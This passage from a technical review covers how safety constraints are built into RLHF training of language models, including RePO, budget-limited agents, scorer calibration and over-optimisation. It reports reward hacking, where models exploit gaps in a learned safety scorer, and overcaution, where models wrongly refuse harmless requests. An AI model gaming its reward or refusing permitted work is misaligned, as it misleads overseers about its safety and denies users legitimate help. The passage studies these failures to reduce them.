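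The improvement did not come from the multiplier alone, since each round also added new labels and, from the second round on, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A narrower test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. High and low weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 below the multiplier. Labeling helpfulness and safety separately also helped. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

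Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic with four answers each. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

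Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives bare refusals the lowest mark and gives higher marks to the explanations and alternatives that the new method teaches. But outside reviewers who never saw OpenAI's policy also preferred the new answers. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

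The failures also became milder. On prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. These two models differ in many other ways, though. Even in the controlled comparison, the example answers changed along with the reward, so the results support the whole method and not the product formula in particular.

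The clearest side effect in Llama 2 was that the model wrongly refused more harmless requests as the developers added safety data. The rate of wrongful refusals stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but was much larger on 210 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### A limit on each answer or on the average

Safe RLHF is the only one of the four designs that limits an average, and it has the weakness of every such limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it "safety compensation", because an answer with a cost of −10 can make up for an unsafe one with a cost of 5. (This is not the Peng of the taxi example.)

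Their algorithm, RePO, charges only for positive costs:

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\max(0,\,C(x,y)).$$

With RePO, an extremely safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one. In the invented example, the dull answer no longer gets credit for being safer than necessary, so it wins only once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 7.5. RePO therefore needs a larger $\lambda$ to change this ranking, but it raises $\lambda$ whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer, up to a fixed maximum, and never lowers it.

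Peng and colleagues tested it on two small models. The table gives the share of safe answers, first according to the learned cost model and then according to GPT-4.

| Training method | Alpaca-7B: cost model | Alpaca-7B: GPT-4 | Llama 3.2-3B: cost model | Llama 3.2-3B: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
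| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on both models and by both measures. The learned reward model also rated RePO's answers as slightly more helpful than before training, and Safe RLHF's as less helpful. RePO's formula forbids every violation, but GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers as unsafe.

Other methods keep a statistical limit but make it stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian approach, training the model under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit and then running a separate safety test. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to rewards by maximising the average reward over the worst share of answers to each prompt.

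*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares a new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Under strict stochastic dominance, the new model must be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. This controls the tail without a numerical limit, but it can reject a sensible change. If the reference were Gamble, Careful would fail, because Careful always does some damage and Gamble usually does none.

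### Tasks with many steps

Reward and return are no longer equivalent when a model works through a task with tools. An agent that deletes one customer record in each of ten tool calls stays within a limit of one per call, but deletes ten in total.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a strict run-level threshold, although for the price of tools and not for harm:

$$R = J\cdot \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{cost}_t \le B\Big].$$

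$J$ is the quality of the final answer. If the summed cost exceeds the budget $B$, the reward is zero. The paper considers training a model directly on this reward impractical, because there are too many possible tool calls and it is hard to tell which ones caused the result. Its method leaves the model unchanged and uses a learned simulation of the tools to guide the choice of tool calls.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) trains with a strict budget on each run. One application is shortening a language model's written reasoning. The strict budget makes the reward sparse, so the method adapts the budget for each prompt as training proceeds. It does not train a single policy for all budgets, since every pair of prompt and budget would need its own trial runs.

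Web agents accumulate several costs at once, such as page requests, waiting time and failed actions. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) argues that most constrained methods, built for one cost and short tasks, do not suit these agents well.

Whether a strict limit is attainable may depend on the task. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined simulated robots trained with four families of constrained methods. In the navigation tasks, runs within the limit either earned little reward or were too rare to bring down the average of the worst tenth of runs. In the locomotion tasks, safe runs were frequent and earned high reward. A language model agent could face either situation, so before tightening the limit, a designer can count how many of the agent's runs are both safe and successful.

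The score may also miss harm done during a long task. OpenAI's two reward models take the prompt and the final response as input, so their scores would miss a harmful tool call that the final response doesn't mention. Dai and colleagues likewise limited their method to single exchanges, but Yuan and colleagues describe users who start with general questions and then push the model for specifics. Each answer in such a conversation might pass the threshold even if the answers together reveal too much.

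### When the score has the wrong level

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still give the wrong amount of harm, which is a problem when the threshold is a limit on a rate. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows the consequence for a model that answers questions about images. The paper's budgets allow harmful help in at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals in at most 10% of benign ones, with an open model judging the answers.

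If the scorer's average is too high by $b$, a multiplier that settles enforces a limit of $\varepsilon-b$ instead of the intended $\varepsilon$. Han's scorer overstated refusals by 0.16, so the effective refusal limit became $0.10-0.16=-0.06$, which no model can meet because a refusal rate can't be negative. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of benign requests, and the resulting pressure to refuse less worked against the limit on harm.

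Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled answers. He used the corrected scores for the penalty and the multiplier, but ranked answers by their raw scores. Each average below is taken over three training runs.

| Training | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budget with raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budget with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

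The refusal figures come from 100 benign prompts. On a larger pool of 400, the refusal rate with corrected scores stayed at or below 2%. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 benign prompts.

In another test, Han kept the stated budget at 10% and distorted a better scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising the probabilities to the power 0.3 made them larger, and both multipliers rose to their maximum of 10. Cubing the probabilities made them smaller, the constraint became inactive, and harm was about 12%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores.

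Han also found that a common training method can cancel the multiplier. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, usually divides their rewards by the spread within the group. On a harmful prompt the penalised reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. The factor $1+\lambda$ scales both the differences between rewards and their spread, so the division cancels it. In Han's runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Dividing reward and cost each by its own spread before combining them prevents the cancellation, and *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robots controlled by vision-language models.

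The evidence is fairly detailed but comes from one author, a small model and code that an AI agent wrote and ran under supervision. A human annotator's check of 200 answers supported the ranking of the methods. The automatic judge had missed 28% of the answers that the annotator considered harmful, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat higher.

### Answers that exploit the score

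Correcting the average doesn't help if training changes which answers the scorer gets wrong. A model that maximises a learned score will find answers that score higher than they should, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

A threshold gives the model a specific target. On Meta's safety test set, Llama 2's cut-off of 0.15 caught 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, the cut-off would remove about 62 answers, 55 of them unsafe. Of the 938 that passed, 45 (4.8%) would be unsafe. If unsafe answers are also more helpful, training will favour the unsafe answers that the safety model misses.

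The other designs depend on the score in the same way. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified answers as safe or unsafe with 85% to 96% accuracy on test data. Peng and colleagues trained RePO against a similar cost model, which rated 96% of answers safe, while GPT-4 rated only 72% safe. Some of this gap comes from differences in the test prompts, and there was already a gap before training. Even so, a designer who looked only at the training score would have been far too confident in the model's safety.

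A flat section above the threshold can reduce the problem, because the model gains little by raising its score further. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on raw scores turned more answers into lists and more often told users to consult a professional, two habits that their reward models overvalued. The log-sigmoid transform greatly reduced both habits. It also gave better results than raw scores at every distance from the starting model, as judged by larger models not used in training. Neither the reference answer nor the curve improved the results alone.

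*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports similar effects from a ceiling on the reward. A lower ceiling reduced the training score but improved the answers in comparisons, as did raising the weight of the KL term from 0.01 to 0.1. A reward curve that rose slowly, then jumped and went flat, led to slow learning at first and reward hacking later. Hard cut-offs have an even sharper jump, so they may cause the same problems.

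*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) criticises a stronger KL term for holding the model near its starting point even where the reward model is reliable. The paper instead adjusts the estimated values of answers so that training searches for the best policy within the range covered by the reward model's training data. In its experiments, this method produced less over-optimisation than the alternatives.

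Developers can also retrain the reward model on the new model's answers, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this in simulations that used a more accurate reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust option, but it left less freedom to improve the score.
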